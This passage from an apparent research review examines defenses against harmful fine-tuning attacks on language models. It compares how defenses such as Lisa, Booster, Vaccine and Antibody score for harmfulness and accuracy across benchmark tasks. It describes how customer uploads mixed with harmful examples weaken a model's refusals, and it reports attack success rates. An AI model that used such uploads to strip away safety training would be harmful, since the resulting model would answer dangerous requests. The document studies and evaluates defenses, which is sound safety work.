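Copying the previous test is reasonable for a team that wants to show its defense beats the previous one, but papers often describe the results more broadly than the tests justify. Huang and colleagues tested Lisa on four tasks, yet their abstract says it maintains accuracy on "the user tasks". For Booster, Huang and colleagues refer to "the performance of downstream tasks". A provider could easily read either phrase as covering its own customers' tasks.

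### The case for a wider suite

Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, argue that every team tests its defense in its own way and that the field needs a common set of tests. They built a toolkit for running defenses on seven fine-tuning datasets:

| Dataset | Kind of work | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Sentiment labels | 5,000 |
| AG News | Topic labels | 5,000 |
| GSM8K | Math reasoning | 5,000 |
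| SAMSum | Summaries of conversations | 1,000 |
| SQL-Gen | Database queries | 1,000 |
| Alpaca | Following instructions | 50,098 |
| Dolly | Answering questions | 14,624 |

The datasets are meant to cover different kinds of application, and their sizes come from earlier papers. None of the datasets comes from medicine, law or finance, but to add one to the toolkit, a researcher only has to supply the file and register it with a few lines of code.

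A wider suite is attractive because nobody knows in advance which kind of data will reveal a problem. For example, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on all seven datasets, with no harmful data, 5% or 30%. They then gave it the harmful requests in AdvBench and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a failure. After fine-tuning on harmless data, plain fine-tuning and Vaccine had failure rates between 12% and 25%, while Lisa's reached 39%. But with 30% harmful data mixed into Alpaca, Lisa failed on only 18.6% of requests, compared with 38.5% for the other two.

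The defense made almost no difference to safety in Lisa's original test, which used a clean set of film reviews. The starting models and safety measures also differed, so the choice of dataset may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, a provider whose customers are mostly honest would want to know about that 39%.

Hossain and colleagues measure utility with two benchmarks of general ability, MT-Bench and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A law firm that pays for a contract model probably also expects it to summarize an email, and accuracy on contracts wouldn't show whether it still can. MMLU accuracy was about 46% for plain fine-tuning and Lisa, whatever the share of harmful data, and between 44% and 46% for Vaccine with 30% harmful data. Most MT-Bench scores were close to 7 out of 10. Hossain and colleagues conclude that none of the defenses harms general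 ability much.

That conclusion is about what the model kept, but a customer pays for what it learns. A model that learned nothing from the upload would keep its MMLU score. EWC might well have passed this test because it held the weights so close to their starting values. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the two benchmarks also indicate roughly how well a method serves the purpose of the fine-tuning, but it's hard to see how they could for a customer who wants database queries. Testing the SQL model on SQL would be more informative, and a wide suite of such task-specific tests would improve on the usual four tasks.

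An average over many tasks can also hide the result on the task that matters. *Antibody* has an average accuracy of 63.5% over its four tasks, slightly above the 62.6% for plain fine-tuning, and does better on SST2, AG News and GSM8K. On AlpacaEval, the only one of the four that requires open-ended writing, its win rate is 58.1%, compared with 61.4% for plain fine-tuning. The difference is three or four of the 105 test prompts in a single run, so it could easily be chance. The task most like professional writing therefore has the weakest evidence. Adding more multiple-choice tests would make the average more precise without improving that evidence.

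### The case for the field's own data

Few researchers, if any, have argued in print that only professional data can show how much a defense reduces professional skill. But the argument follows naturally from the survey's requirement that a defense leave the model about as good at the user's own task, which for a hospital would be hospital work. The LessWrong post *immunization against harmful fine tuning attacks* similarly seeks models that "remain adaptable to harmless purposes" while they resist attacks. Those purposes include drafting a discharge letter as well as sorting news stories.

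On this view, MMLU measures what a model still knows after fine-tuning, and GSM8K measures whether it can get better at school math. Neither involves the vocabulary, long documents or house rules that a professional customer wants the model to learn.

The closest support is in *Do as I Do (Safely)*, where Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) distinguish task-specific fine-tuning from training a model to follow instructions in general. By task-specific they mean training on data with clear right answers, such as multiple-choice questions, and they argue that its safety risks need separate study. This supports the idea that the kind of data matters, but it doesn't show that the profession matters, because SST2 and GSM8K would also count as task-specific under their definition.

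The survey gives a more direct reason to worry about the choice of data. Fine-tuning on SST2 slightly raised the model's loss on harmful answers, making them less probable. Fine-tuning on GSM8K slightly lowered that loss, but less than harmful data did. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two differ because GSM8K's math problems with worked answers look more like harmful questions with answers than SST2's one-word labels do. This gives some support to the earlier worry that Booster, which makes the same loss fall slowly, could also slow a customer's training.

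So far, though, the feared loss of performance hasn't appeared on GSM8K. In the *Antibody* experiments, Booster reached 16.3% on it and plain fine-tuning only 10.9%. GSM8K's resemblance to harmful data in form was not enough to make Booster a hindrance. Because GSM8K covers only school math, it can't show whether a resemblance in subject matter would be enough.

Professional data might change the safety score too. The survey cites Hsiung's finding that safety training is more fragile when the customer's data resembles the data used for that training. A toxicologist's questions are closer to a set of dangerous questions than film reviews are. A provider that relied on film reviews could therefore misjudge both safety and utility.

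Testing on professional data raises serious practical problems. Patient records and client files are private, and expert graders are expensive. ChatDoctor, the only professional dataset in the survey's list, uses BERTScore instead of doctors to grade answers. BERTScore compares a numerical representation of the model's answer with that of a reference answer, so an answer that recommends ten times the right dose could still score as very similar. A provider might learn less from medical data with a poor grading method than from GSM8K, where at least the final number is right or wrong.

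It's also unclear how narrow a field should be. If a news-labeling test can't show how much a defense hurts performance in medicine, a test on radiology reports may not show how much it hurts performance in psychiatry. Taken strictly, the argument would require a new test for every customer, which wouldn't help a provider that must fix its settings in advance.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about what a model learns from the small tasks. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama-2 7B scored 0% on both SST2 and AG News before fine-tuning, 2.7% on GSM8K and 4.2% on AlpacaEval. It attributes the low scores to the required output format or to the need for complex reasoning. Format seems the more likely explanation for SST2, since random guesses between "positive" and "negative" would be right about half the time.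 If the model could already recognize a negative review and only had to learn how to answer, 95% accuracy shows that a defense lets it learn an answer format. Supporters of small tasks can fairly reply that EWC interfered even with learning the format.

A provider might need to know only which defense reduces performance least, not the exact reduction. Small tasks could show this if defenses ranked in the same order across different kinds of work, but the order doesn't always hold even among the usual four tasks. In the *Antibody* experiments, *Antibody* had the highest accuracy on SST2 and AG News, while Booster had the highest on GSM8K and AlpacaEval. Some of those gaps are small, so the results cast doubt on the ranking's reliability but don't prove it unreliable.

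Training settings are also disputed. In their survey, Huang and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.00001 because it didn't raise the harmful score much and was still enough to learn SST2 well. They consider that combination attractive to a commercial provider. This holds for film reviews, but a more difficult skill might need larger steps or longer training, as GSM8K did in the Vaccine experiments. *Antidote* (2024) reports that existing defenses commonly depend on a small learning rate and few passes over the data, and considers this a weakness. When *Antibody* increased the number of passes from 10 to 100, Booster's harmful score rose significantly, and it also rose quickly with the learning rate. An easy task may therefore make a defense look safer than it would be in professional use, because the model can learn the task under gentle settings that also protect its refusals. A wider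 choice of datasets doesn't solve this by itself if the learning rate stays the same, as it did for summaries and database queries in the work of Hossain and colleagues.

The last disagreement is about what accuracy on the customer's task leaves out. People who favor general benchmarks worry that the model will lose abilities the customer did not think to test. People who favor professional data worry about errors within the job itself, because accuracy gives a missed liability clause and a misspelled heading the same weight if each makes one answer wrong. A provider could run MMLU to look for lost abilities, but it would need a lawyer, or at least a grading scheme written by one, to judge how serious the mistakes in a contract review were.

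## What a model learns from SST2, AG News and GSM8K

A model's accuracy before fine-tuning is the best clue to how much it has to learn from these tasks. Vaccine reports that Llama2-7B, after safety training and before training on any customer data, scored 17.6% on SST2, 28.8% on AG News and 2.2% on GSM8K. In Lisa, a model trained only on safety data scored 3.56% on SST2 and 4.30% on GSM8K.

### Worse than a coin toss

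Scores this far below the 50% expected from guessing on SST2 suggest that the model hardly ever replied with "positive" or "negative", as does the 0% reported earlier for Llama-2 7B. If the model had always replied with one of those two words, it could have been wrong about 96% of the reviews only if it could tell good ones from bad ones.

Other results support this inference. In one Lisa experiment, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 5,000 harmful examples and no film reviews. SST2 accuracy was then 20.87% for the model with ordinary safety training and 0.11% for the one with Vaccine, which is one correct answer out of 872. Both models gave harmful answers to more than half of the harmful prompts, so they probably weren't refusing to discuss films. A habit of writing full sentences would explain the scores better. When 500 of the 5,000 examples were film reviews, accuracy was 89.68%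 and 82.11% respectively.

Some sample answers from Huang and colleagues show the problem. For example, a model fine-tuned with EWC wrote a news summary instead of the label "World". But an answer in the wrong form can also be wrong in substance, as when the same model used two full sentences to describe a negative film review as "overall positive".

The starting scores on the other tasks are harder to interpret. Guessing among four news categories gives 25%, so a score of 28.8% could come from a model that guesses every time or from one that seldom gives a label but is usually right when it does. On GSM8K, guessing would almost never produce the right number, so a score of 2.2% could come from a model that can't do the math or from one that answers in the wrong form.

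*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) provides a precedent for the explanation of the SST2 scores. It reports that T0, an early instruction-trained model, did worse than random guessing on classification tasks, mainly because only 64% of its answers were in the right format.

### Learning the form and learning the skill

If a model fails a task before fine-tuning because its answers have the wrong form, fine-tuning might teach it only the right form. This would fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style of answer to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measured how much information it takes to adapt a pretrained model to a task, and often found that a few kilobytes were enough.

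The SST2 labels contain even less information. Each label is one of two words, so the labels for 900 film reviews carry at most 900 bits, or about 113 bytes. The reviews add some information about what the inputs look like. A model probably doesn't learn to understand criticism from so little data, but it could plausibly learn to reply with one word.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, observed the two kinds of learning separately. They fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model, to say whether one sentence follows from another by answering "True" or "False". They also made a copy of the data with the labels shuffled, which could teach the model to answer "True" or "False" but not when to give each answer.

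They then compared the gradients from the two datasets by measuring the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. At the start of training the cosine was about 1, so the real labels pushed the weights in almost the same direction as the meaningless ones. By step 400 the cosine had fallen to about 0.2, and nearly all the answers had the right form. The model had learned the format first, and most of what remained to learn was the content.

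This result makes it plausible that the early jump in SST2 accuracy comes from format. But a typical Vaccine run takes 4,000 steps, passing 20 times over 1,000 examples in batches of five. If Llama2-7B learned the format as quickly as mT5 did, it would have about nine-tenths of the run left to get better at judging reviews. The models and settings differ too much to say how much of that time it needed.

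Results from other kinds of fine-tuning are also mixed. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, random guesses in the right format scored 42.6%, about the same score as a model fine-tuned on a handful of examples per task. *Amuro and Char* (2024) similarly concludes that fine-tuning teaches a model how to format its answers for a task.

*OraclePhys* (2026) shows that fine-tuning can teach a specialist subject. Its models trained on structural mechanics problems and had to give a ranking in the test. At first, two of the fine-tuned models did worse than the untrained one. When every prompt included two worked examples showing the required form, neither did worse. Models trained on full rankings still had a clear lead, so they had learned some mechanics, but models trained on yes-or-no answers did no better than the untrained model.

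If that holds more widely, how much a model learns depends on how much the training answers spell out. A one-word sentiment label spells out very little, a worked math solution spells out more, and a lawyer's explanation of why a clause is unacceptable might spell out more still.

*From Style to Facts* (2025) adds that fine-tuning is usually much better at adapting a model to a task than at teaching it new facts. Facts that appear only as steps in a chain of reasoning are especially hard to learn. A law firm's past reviews are full of such facts, since a lawyer who rejects a liability cap may never state the firm's general policy on caps. A defense could make it harder for a model to learn these facts without affecting how well it learns a format, and SST2 results would not show the difference.

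The worked-example check from *OraclePhys* would take little compute to run on the usual tasks. Like *OraclePhys*, *ListQA* (2026) includes examples in the prompt to distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to understand the required format. The prompts in the Vaccine and Lisa experiments contain an instruction but no examples. If the safety-trained Llama2-7B scored 90% on SST2 after seeing four labeled reviews in its prompt, it would have had little left to learn from fine-tuning except the format.

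### One defense, two tasks

The clearest contrast between an easy task and a hard one comes from Lisa, which alternates between safety data and customer data and penalizes movement of the weights in each phase. Huang and colleagues varied how they divided every 1,000 training steps between the two kinds of data:

| Safety steps / customer steps | SST2: HS | SST2: FA | GSM8K: HS | GSM8K: FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
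| 1,000 / 0 | 33.80 | 3.56 | 33.80 | 4.30 |
| 900 / 100 | 35.30 | 94.61 | 35.50 | 18.70 |
| 700 / 300 | 37.10 | 94.50 | 35.30 | 18.20 |
| 500 / 500 | 37.90 | 94.38 | 35.40 | 17.30 |
| 300 / 700 | 39.60 | 94.72 | 35.50 | 15.30 |
| 100 / 900 | 40.90 | 95.07 | 34.90 | 14.30 |
| 0 / 1,000 | 32.00 | 86.01 | 34.00 | 4.20 |

On SST2, the model reached 94.61% accuracy when 100 of every 1,000 training steps used the customer's data. Raising that to 900 steps added less than half a percentage point. If each run had the usual total of 20,000 steps, the model reached 94.61% after about two passes over the customer's data, compared with 20 passes in plain fine-tuning.

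GSM8K accuracy stayed between 14% and 19% in all the mixed settings, and it fell as the model spent more time on math. Huang and colleagues write that accuracy on both tasks rises with the number of customer steps until there are too many, but on GSM8K the mixed setting with the fewest customer steps did best. They don't explain the fall, and it's hard to see why more practice under the same penalty would make a model worse at math.

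In the last row, where the penalty alone held the weights near their starting values, the weights moved only a little. That was enough for the model to learn most of what SST2 tests, and it scored 86.01%. But it learned none of what GSM8K tests, where its score of 4.20% was no better than that of a model trained on no math problems.

#### Retained gain

Models differ in accuracy before fine-tuning, so their accuracy afterward doesn't show how much a defense let them learn. Retained gain corrects for this by measuring a model's improvement under a defense as a share of its improvement from plain fine-tuning.

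The first row of the table supplies the accuracy before any customer data. With 10% harmful data, the main SST2 experiment gave 94.84% for Lisa and 94.95% for plain fine-tuning:

(94.84 − 3.56) / (94.95 − 3.56) = 91.28 / 91.39 = 99.9%

For GSM8K, a comparison of several base models gives 17.90% for Lisa on Llama2-7B and 22.10% for plain fine-tuning:

(17.90 − 4.30) / (22.10 − 4.30) = 13.60 / 17.80 = 76%

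So Lisa kept practically all of the improvement on film reviews, but how much it kept on math is uncertain because the paper gives two GSM8K results for what should be the same settings. The comparison of base models gives 17.90%, which means Lisa kept about three-quarters of the improvement. The table above gives 14.30% for the default split of 100 and 900 steps, which lowers that share to 56%.

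Retained gain can also make a defense look better than it is when much of the improvement comes from learning the answer format. With the penalty alone, Lisa's retained gain on SST2 is 90%. It falls to 80% if the starting point is set at 50%, the score of a model that knows the format and guesses. If the model could already judge most reviews before fine-tuning, the retained share of any real gain in skill would be lower still, but it can't be calculated without knowing what the model could do at the start.

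### A ceiling and a floor

Llama2-7B's accuracy on SST2 stops rising at around 95%. In the Lisa experiments, plain fine-tuning reached 95.07% with 1,000 examples and 94.95% with 5,000. A task has a *ceiling* when scores bunch together at the top and no longer reflect differences in ability. A defense that slowed learning might therefore end with the same accuracy as plain fine-tuning.

On GSM8K the trouble is at the other end of the scale. With Llama2-7B, most of the scores for plain fine-tuning and for reasonable defenses lie between about 15% and 24%, so the model still gets at least three problems in four wrong. This is a *floor*: the task is so hard that even a large difference in skill may change the score by only a few points. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 60% of the time. It will solve about 8% of such problems. If a defense lowers the rate per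 step to 50%, the model will solve about 3%. That is a serious loss of skill, but it appears as a gap of five points. (These rates are invented, and they treat the steps as independent.)

A sample answer from Huang and colleagues shows what a model with a very low GSM8K score has learned. The problem asks how many jewels Siobhan has, and the right answer is 23. After plain fine-tuning, Llama2-7B wrote in its working that 5 + 24 = 39 and gave a final answer of 1. It had learned the layout of a GSM8K solution, including the closing line that states the final answer, but it couldn't do the arithmetic.

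The floor also makes noise more important. Plain fine-tuning improved the score by only 17.8 points, and Lisa's two default results differ by 3.6 points, a fifth of that improvement. A single run could easily suggest that a defense lowers task performance when it doesn't, or the reverse.

### Newer models start much higher

The next table gives accuracy before fine-tuning and after plain fine-tuning on data that includes some harmful examples. Some of the figures come from *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) and *Beyond Average Safety* (2026). Llama2-7B dates from 2023, and its row gives results for the model with Vaccine.

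| Model and source | SST2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues | 17.6 → 93.8 | 28.8 → 89.2 | 2.2 → 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* | 87.2 → 95.9 | 83.2 → 89.9 | 56.6 → 81.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* | – | – | 73.4 → 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *GradShield* | – | 75 → 92 | 86 → 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Beyond Average Safety* | 99.5 → 99.5 | 98.5 → 98.0 | 18.5 → 35.5 |

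Newer models usually follow the instruction to reply with a label, so most of the easy improvement on SST2 is gone. Their GSM8K scores are mostly no longer near the bottom of the scale, but in several cases fine-tuning now has little room to raise them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained two points from fine-tuning on GSM8K in one paper and lost three in another.

A high starting score can hide a total failure to learn. In *Beyond Average Safety*, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters started at 94.0% on SST2 and 17.0% on GSM8K after a round of safety training. Fine-tuning without a defense raised these scores to 97.3% and 63.3%. With Safe LoRA, a defense that edits the weight changes after fine-tuning, the scores were 95.2% and 13.5%. Safe LoRA erased the entire gain on GSM8K, yet its SST2 score was only about two points lower than without a defense. *Beyond Average Safety* treats GSM8K as the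 most informative of the three tasks because accuracy there is far from its limit.

A drop of a few points on SST2 can also be a large share of the gain from fine-tuning. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* introduces PACT, a defense that mainly keeps the model's probabilities stable for words that matter in refusals. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PACT scored 92.8% on SST2, about three points below plain fine-tuning. The model started at 87.2%, so PACT's retained gain was only 65%. Its retained gain on GSM8K was 97%, so a defense doesn't always reduce the gain more on math problems.

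*GradShield* uses AG News to test a defense that removes training examples that seem likely to weaken the model's refusals and then fine-tunes normally on the rest. Accuracy was 75% before fine-tuning, 92% after plain fine-tuning and 91% with the defense, so the defense retained 94% of the gain. That is reassuring, and expected from a method that leaves the learning step alone. But the test had only 100 news items, so the defense lowered the score by a single item, and one item more or less would change the retained gain by six percentage points.

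Retained gain is only useful when plain fine-tuning clearly improves accuracy, which it did not do for the same model on GSM8K. Accuracy was 86% before fine-tuning, 83% after plain fine-tuning and 87% with GradShield. GradShield's retained gain is therefore 1 / −3, or −33%, even though its accuracy was the highest of the three.

#### Scoring rules matter more than the model

The three starting scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K are 18.5%, 73.4% and 86%. The model's math ability can't vary that much, so the differences must come from the prompts or the scoring. *Beyond Average Safety* limits answers to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a model that explains its reasoning at length might be cut off before it reaches the final number. If so, part of the later improvement comes from learning to write shorter solutions, and GSM8K is also partly a test of format.

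On the two classification tasks, the same paper counts an answer as correct if the right label appears anywhere in it, so a reply that discussed all four news categories would get full marks. This may be why its 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 100% on AG News before any extra training and 89% after plain fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 500 labeled news items probably taught the model to give only one label, so its mistakes began to count. It's unlikely to have made the model worse at recognizing news.

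### When the label is the product

Many customers do want fine-tuning to teach a model a format. A company may already have a model that understands its support emails and need it only to reply with one of twelve department names that the company's software can read. Testing whether a defended model can learn to give the right label in the right form is realistic for that customer. Huang and colleagues describe users who upload labeled data as the most common case for fine-tuning services.

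Labeling can also be serious work. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) deals with fine-tuning models to mark prompts as safe or unsafe, which is a two-way choice like SST2's but with much higher stakes. *Mix-CPT* (2024) describes a method that first teaches a model the knowledge of a specialist field through continued pretraining on a mixture of data, then uses a few examples to teach it the task format. A hospital that bought a medical model built this way might need fine-tuning only for the second step, and Lisa's near-perfect retained gain on SST2 would be good evidence for that hospital.

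This defense of the simple tasks is strongest for older models. A customer whose categories are as familiar as "positive" and "negative" can now often get good results from a prompt, and would fine-tune mainly to make a small, cheap model more consistent. Customers gain most from fine-tuning when their labels follow rules the model has never seen, as when a bank divides suspicious payments into its own nine risk classes. AG News may come closer to this than SST2 does, because a story about a software company's profits could reasonably go under Business or Sci/Tech, and the model has to learn which label the dataset uses for such stories. Some of the 17-point improvement in *GradShield* might come from this kind of learning. One could measure how much by counting how many of the model's errors before fine-tuning were valid labels in the wrong category.

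## Whether the ranking of defenses survives a change of task

Several teams ran the same defenses on SST2, AG News, GSM8K and AlpacaEval, so the tables in their papers offer a first check on whether simple tasks at least rank defenses correctly. If a ranking on film reviews (SST2) doesn't hold for grade-school math (GSM8K), there is little reason to trust it for contract review.

### The safest defense changes with the task

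In the Booster experiments, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on each of the four tasks with 10% harmful data. These are the harmful scores:

| Method | SST2 | AG News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 33.7 | 30.7 | 14.8 | 40.7 | 30.0 |
| Lisa | 23.7 | 16.8 | 5.1 | 14.3 | 15.0 |
| RepNoise | 32.1 | 27.3 | 16.6 | 36.5 | 28.1 |
| Vaccine | 28.3 | 25.2 | 3.7 | 43.4 | 25.2 |
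| Booster | 8.3 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 36.7 | 14.6 |

The five methods rank in the same order on SST2 and AG News, with Booster far ahead. On GSM8K, Vaccine has the lowest score. On AlpacaEval, Lisa leads by 22 points, and Vaccine does worse than no defense.

Booster removed 75% of the harmful score on SST2 but only 10% on AlpacaEval. Huang and colleagues conclude that Booster extends to more complicated tasks such as GSM8K and AlpacaEval, but this overstates the AlpacaEval result, a reduction of four points out of 41. Booster and Lisa look about equally safe on average, with harmful scores of 14.6 and 15.0, yet a provider whose customers mostly want labels should probably choose a different defense from one whose customers mostly want written answers.

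Choosing a defense is harder when accuracy is considered alongside harmfulness. Lisa had the lowest accuracy of the five methods on every task, and on SST2, AG News and GSM8K at least one other defense beat it on both scores. A provider that tested only those three tasks would have discarded Lisa, even though it prevented by far the most harm on AlpacaEval while lowering the win rate by about four points. No other defense beat Booster on both scores on any of the four tasks, so a provider that chose it from the SST2 results alone would have made a reasonable choice.

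The swap between Lisa and Booster on AlpacaEval looks real, but Vaccine's first place on GSM8K may have come from chance or from some detail of the training. *Antibody* reran all three defenses on the same model and tasks with 20% harmful data. Booster was again safer than Lisa on SST2 (a harmful score of 14.3 against 22.9) and AG News, and Lisa was again much safer on AlpacaEval (11.4 against 36.9). But Vaccine's harmful score on GSM8K was 23.6, about the same as the 23.9 for plain fine-tuning. With 10% harmful data, the ratio in the Booster experiments, Vaccine scored 13.1, well above Booster's 2.9 and Lisa's 3.8.

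The defense that *Antibody* introduces has the same trouble with AlpacaEval. Its harmful score was below 1.5 on the other three tasks but 24.2 on AlpacaEval, more than twice Lisa's. The way it works suggests a reason. During fine-tuning, Antibody gives each uploaded example a weight that rises with the score

r = log [ p(uploaded answer | prompt) / p(refusal | prompt) ]

A safety-trained model should assign a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so Antibody should give harmful examples low scores and small weights. But the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a paragraph will normally score far lower than a one-word label. In an SST2 upload, the film reviews have one-word answers and the harmful examples have long ones, so length alone helps to tell them apart. AlpacaEval's harmless answers are also long, so length helps less there.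 This is an inference from the formula, but if it's right, a law firm's contract reviews would be as hard for Antibody to separate from harmful data as AlpacaEval's answers are.

Training length could also explain the swap between Lisa and Booster. Both teams made 100 passes over the AlpacaEval data and only 20 over the other datasets. Lisa repeatedly trains on safety examples during fine-tuning, whereas Booster is applied only beforehand, so long training might weaken Booster more. The tables can't show whether the ranking changed because of the kind of writing or the extra passes.

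### Putting a number on the agreement

Kendall's tau (τ) measures how far two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of methods and asks whether the same one is ahead on both tasks. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree, then

τ = (C − D) / (total number of pairs)

Two identical rankings give 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and unrelated rankings give values around 0. Five methods make ten pairs.

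For Lisa, Huang and colleagues ran five safety-trained methods on Mistral-7B, another model from 2023. One of them, VLGuard, simply mixes safety examples into the customer's data. The table gives accuracy on each task, with the rank in brackets:

| Method | SST2 | AG News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | 95.99 (1) | 89.60 (4) | 28.00 (1) | 41.35 (4) |
| Alternation without Lisa's penalty | 95.53 (2) | 91.20 (2) | 23.40 (3) | 41.75 (3) |
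| VLGuard | 95.18 (3) | 90.00 (3) | 22.80 (4) | 43.27 (2) |
| Plain fine-tuning | 93.92 (4) | 91.90 (1) | 24.30 (2) | 45.63 (1) |
| Vaccine | 81.77 (5) | 85.70 (5) | 8.90 (5) | 10.68 (5) |

Between SST2 and GSM8K, the only real change is that plain fine-tuning moves up from fourth to second, passing VLGuard and the alternation. Two pairs therefore disagree and eight agree:

τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

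Between SST2 and AlpacaEval, the top four methods reverse their order completely. All six pairs among them disagree, and only the four pairs that include Vaccine agree:

τ = (4 − 6) / 10 = −0.2

The rankings on SST2 and AG News have a τ of 0, even though both tasks require only a label. All these comparisons are only suggestive, because there are just five methods and the gaps between them are small. Two random orderings of five methods would reach a τ of 0.6 or more about 12% of the time.

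Vaccine came last on all four tasks, so testing on SST2 alone would have identified it as the worst method. But it would not have shown how much worse Vaccine does on other tasks. With Vaccine, Mistral-7B kept 87% of plain fine-tuning's accuracy on SST2 and 93% on AG News, but only 37% on GSM8K and 23% on AlpacaEval. The ceiling and floor effects described earlier distort these percentages, but they can hardly explain an AlpacaEval win rate of 11% instead of 46%. A provider that badly needs safety might accept the six-point loss on AG News and then find that the model's written answers were much worse.

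### Seven methods on a newer model

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, compare more defenses, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of these are new here. BDS scores the uploaded examples during training, and STAR-DSS reshapes the safety objective. Antidote, Panacea and One-shot FT repair the model after fine-tuning, by pruning weights, by perturbing them and by a brief round of safety training, respectively. With 10% harmful data, accuracy was as follows:

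| Method | SST2 | AG News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.4 | 83.0 | 72.1 | 74.8 |
| BDS | 91.6 | 81.5 | 75.6 | 73.1 |
| One-shot FT | 90.5 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 75.1 |
| Panacea | 89.8 | 78.7 | 75.3 | 73.6 |
| STAR-DSS | 85.8 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| Antidote | 84.8 | 71.5 | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| Lisa | 74.5 | 70.4 | 76.7 | 69.3 |

The seven methods form 21 pairs. Twenty of them have the same order on SST2 and AG News, so Kendall's τ is 0.90. Between SST2 and AlpacaEval, τ is 0.43. Between SST2 and GSM8K, ten pairs have the same order, ten are reversed and one is a tie, so τ is 0. Many of the gaps on GSM8K and AlpacaEval are small enough to be chance, but Lisa shifts by more than that, from 18 points behind plain fine-tuning on SST2's film reviews to almost five points ahead on GSM8K's math problems.

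Zhang and colleagues suggest that Lisa and Antidote lose accuracy on AG News because they disrupt the structured reasoning a model acquires in fine-tuning. That's hard to reconcile with Lisa's first place on GSM8K, which needs much more reasoning than sorting news does.

A better explanation may be that this model had little to gain from fine-tuning on GSM8K. In *GradShield*, plain fine-tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score by three points, and here five of the six defenses beat plain fine-tuning on the same task. If fine-tuning slightly damages a skill the model already has, a defense that keeps the weights near their starting point will protect that skill and score well. The same restraint hurts on SST2, where the model still has to learn how to answer. If this explanation is right, Lisa scored well on GSM8K because it prevented learning, whereas a professional customer wants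 the model to learn.

#### One repair, two labeling tasks

Zhang and colleagues' own defense, SLDR, gives a cleaner comparison because they could switch one part of it off. To build it, they strengthened and weakened each of the model's layers in turn and counted how often the model then refused harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "kill time". After the customer's fine-tuning, SLDR uses 100 safety examples to retrain only the layer that increased refusals most when strengthened and the layer that reduced them most. It then sends questions that look harmful to the repaired version of the model and the rest to the version the customer trained.

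When Zhang and colleagues sent every question to the repaired version instead, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on SST2 (from 93.0% to 91.4%) and by 11.6 points on AG News (from 84.3% to 72.7%). So a defense can reduce accuracy by very different amounts on two labeling tasks, even when defenses rank almost identically on both.

With the sorting switched on, SLDR's accuracy was within 0.3 points of plain fine-tuning on all four tasks. This was nearly guaranteed, because film reviews and math problems seldom look harmful and so go to the undefended version. The table above omits SLDR for this reason. The sorting compares a question's internal representation with those of known harmful and harmless questions. If it classed a toxicologist's question as harmful, the less accurate, defended version would answer. The four tasks don't measure how often this would happen.

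#### Film reviews and code

The best evidence in favor of SST2 comes from an extra experiment in *SPARD*, which used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to compare four methods on SST2's film reviews and on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get past the model's refusals.

| Method | SST2: accuracy | SST2: attack success | MBPP: accuracy | MBPP: attack success |
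|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | 94.84 | 33.4 | 61.0 | 35.0 |
| SPARD | 94.50 | 21.6 | 59.0 | 14.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 94.38 | 44.4 | 58.8 | 65.2 |
| Lisa | 93.81 | 26.8 | 54.2 | 27.2 |

The four methods rank in the same order on both tasks, for accuracy and for safety. Writing code is very different from labeling film reviews, so this agreement counts in the simple task's favor. But Lisa is last in accuracy on SST2 by only 0.6 points, or about five reviews in the usual test set of 872, compared with 4.6 points on code. From the SST2 results alone, a sensible reader would have concluded that Lisa was as accurate as plain fine-tuning.

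Zhang and colleagues also tried a coding task, on which BDS scored 63.4% and plain fine-tuning scored 59.8%. On SST2, BDS was slightly less accurate than plain fine-tuning.

A defense doesn't always reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that DeepAlign, which moderately reduced harm, lost accuracy on SST2 and AG News in particular. Lisa's biggest losses on Llama 3.1 were also on these two labeling tasks. Because easy tasks sometimes exaggerate the loss, a provider can't estimate the loss on harder tasks by adding a few points to the loss on easy ones.

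### The same task on a different model

Lisa's average accuracy on SST2 in Zhang and colleagues' main test was 74.17%, compared with 92.39% for plain fine-tuning. In Lisa's own main test, the loss was about half a point. Zhang and colleagues used fewer training examples, which explains a little of the difference, since Lisa lost about four points in its own paper when Huang and colleagues used only 1,000 examples. Most of the rest probably comes from the base model. The next table shows SST2 accuracy with 10% harmful data, again from Zhang and colleagues:

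| Base model | Plain fine-tuning | Lisa | STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.4 | 74.5 | 85.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.8 | 73.7 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.6 | 93.4 | 93.1 |
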